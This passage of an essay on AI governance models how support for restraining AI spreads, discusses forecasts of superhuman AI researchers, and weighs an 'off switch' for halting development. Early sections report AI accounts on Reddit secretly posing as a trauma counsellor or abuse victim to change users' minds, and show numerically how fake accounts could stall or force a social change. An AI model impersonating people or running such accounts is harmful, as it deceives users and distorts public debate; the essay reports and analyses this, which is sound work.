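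On social media, people may not know they are talking to a machine. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or an abuse victim. According to the researchers' draft, the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists have not been able to check the result properly.

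Fake accounts could stop a cascade without persuading anyone of anything, because thresholds depend on how many others seem to be acting. If accounts equal to a share b of the population pose as people who will never change, real adoption of x looks like:

x/(1 + b)

In the opening example of a threshold curve, a committed minority of 12 percent brought in everyone. Fake opponents equal to 3 percent of the population would stall the same change at about 26 percent, and fake opponents equal to 10 percent would stall it at about 19 percent. A real minority of 10 percent stalled at 17 percent on its own, but fake supporters equal to another 2 percent of the population would carry the change to everyone. The calculation assumes that people can't recognize the fakes and meet them as often as they meet anyone else.

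People were faking public support before language models existed. In 2017 the US government invited comments on its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million for the other side. AI makes each message different, so fakes are harder to detect. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, who replied to those written by an early language model almost as often as to those written by people.

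There is little sign so far that fake accounts have affected the AI disputes, although Barnett mentions an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that attacked the industry's critics. Suspicion may do more lasting damage, because a politician who assumes that most messages are fake will ignore the real ones as well. Campaigners would then have to rely on things that are hard to fake, such as votes, resignations and full council chambers, which opponents of data centres already have.

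### The timing condition

A turn to restraint comes in time only if:

time for support to spread + time to make and enforce rules < time until restraint fails

Many changes spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they run out of people to convert. The simplest equation for this is logistic growth. If x is the share that supports restraint and r is the growth rate, the ratio x/(1 − x) is multiplied by e^r each year. At 10 percent support the ratio is 1/9 and at 50 percent it is 1, so it has to grow ninefold. The time this takes is:

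ln 9 / r, or about 2.2/r

Here x should be the share of decision-makers, weighted by their power over AI development, who would support a binding limit. It can't be the share of the public that tells pollsters it wants AI to slow down, because that is already above half. Nobody has measured x, so the numbers below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
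| Growth rate r, per year | 3 | 0.4 |
| From 10% to 50% support | 9 months | 5.5 years |
| Making and enforcing rules | 6 months | 2 years |
| Total | 15 months | 7.5 years |
| Finished, if support is 10% in December 2026 | Late February 2028 | Mid-2034 |

The slow rate is about the rate at which electric cars spread in Norway between 2015 and 2024. American support for gay marriage grew much more slowly, at a rate of about 0.07, which would make the first step take 30 years. School closures in March 2020 spread far faster than the fast case. The starting point matters almost as much as the rate. Compared with starting from 10 percent, reaching 50 percent takes more than twice as long from 1 percent and half as long from 25 percent.

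Logistic growth also assumes that support is already feeding on itself. Below the critical mass, no amount of time would be enough.

### What current forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects very powerful AI soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, though their methods give a range of dates. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

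| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their main model, limited to cases that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's judgement about research continues | July to September 2027 |
| Recent growth in the automation of Anthropic's research continues | Late 2027 |
| Recent growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account, continues | Mid-2028 |

Such a system would be dangerous by Barnett's definition, and he considers that step almost impossible to reverse. If restraint fails at the end of 2027, even the fast case finishes about two months too late. It would finish in time, in mid-October 2027, if 25 percent of decision-makers already supported restraint. It would also finish in time if governments had rules ready that took only one month to put into force.

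The forecast relies heavily on an estimate about a single company. The evaluator METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), adds that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

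The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been only about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change in their expectations. Less than three months later they brought the date forward sharply, after a speed-up that had less than a 4 percent chance under their most aggressive model. Given how much this surprised them, progress could also turn out slower than they now expect.

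Others expect slower change. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median date for fully automated AI research at early 2031, with a one in four chance that it arrives by mid-2028. FutureSearch (2025), which had helped with the original scenario, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did. Both forecasts predate METR's estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, however fast it improves in the laboratory.

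With a date of early 2031, the fast case would be almost three years early, but the slow case would still be more than three years late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, dependence will also grow slowly. That would help less with the other pathways, because chips can spread and algorithms can improve without any hospital changing how it works.

The two sides of the timing condition also affect each other. Clearer danger would probably make support grow faster. But governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips first, as Barnett warns, and developers may rush to finish their next model. A long public campaign could therefore shorten the time it has to succeed.

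### If there is no single closing date

Barnett concedes that his pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before training a model, developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do. Different kinds of restraint would also fail at different times. A cap on computing power would stop working once small clusters could train dangerous models, but a government could still make developers liable for harm or ban AI from controlling weapons.

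The timing condition survives this objection if a risk takes the place of the date. Suppose each year brings a steady risk h of losing the option. The chance that it still exists after T years is:

e^(−hT)

If h is 0.3, another illustrative number, the chance is about 69 percent at the end of the fast case and 11 percent at the end of the slow one. Each month of delay then removes about 2.5 percent of whatever chance remains, but there is no deadline after which effort is pointless.

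That is an argument for acting quickly, but rules made in haste can be bad. Monitored data centres, chips that report their location and regular interviews with researchers would give governments a great deal of power, and rules are also subject to hysteresis, so bad ones could be hard to reverse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a halt but rate the risk that it locks in something harmful, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium. They give the same rating to continued light regulation and a high one to an American government race for superintelligence. They also list slower benefits from AI as a drawback of a halt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that using the state to control AI shifts the burden onto the state, which people must then control by other means.

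Barnett and Scher propose building an "off switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Governments would locate existing chips, develop ways to monitor them and begin talks with rivals, but would not yet stop anyone from training a model. This would shorten the second term of the timing condition while sacrificing fairly little, and leave more time to argue about the rules themselves. Expiry dates could limit the damage from rules that turn out badly, although supporters of a limit that lapsed every year would have to win its renewal each time. An off switch could still be abused, since a government that can see what every large data centre is doing could use that knowledge for other purposes long before it halts anything.
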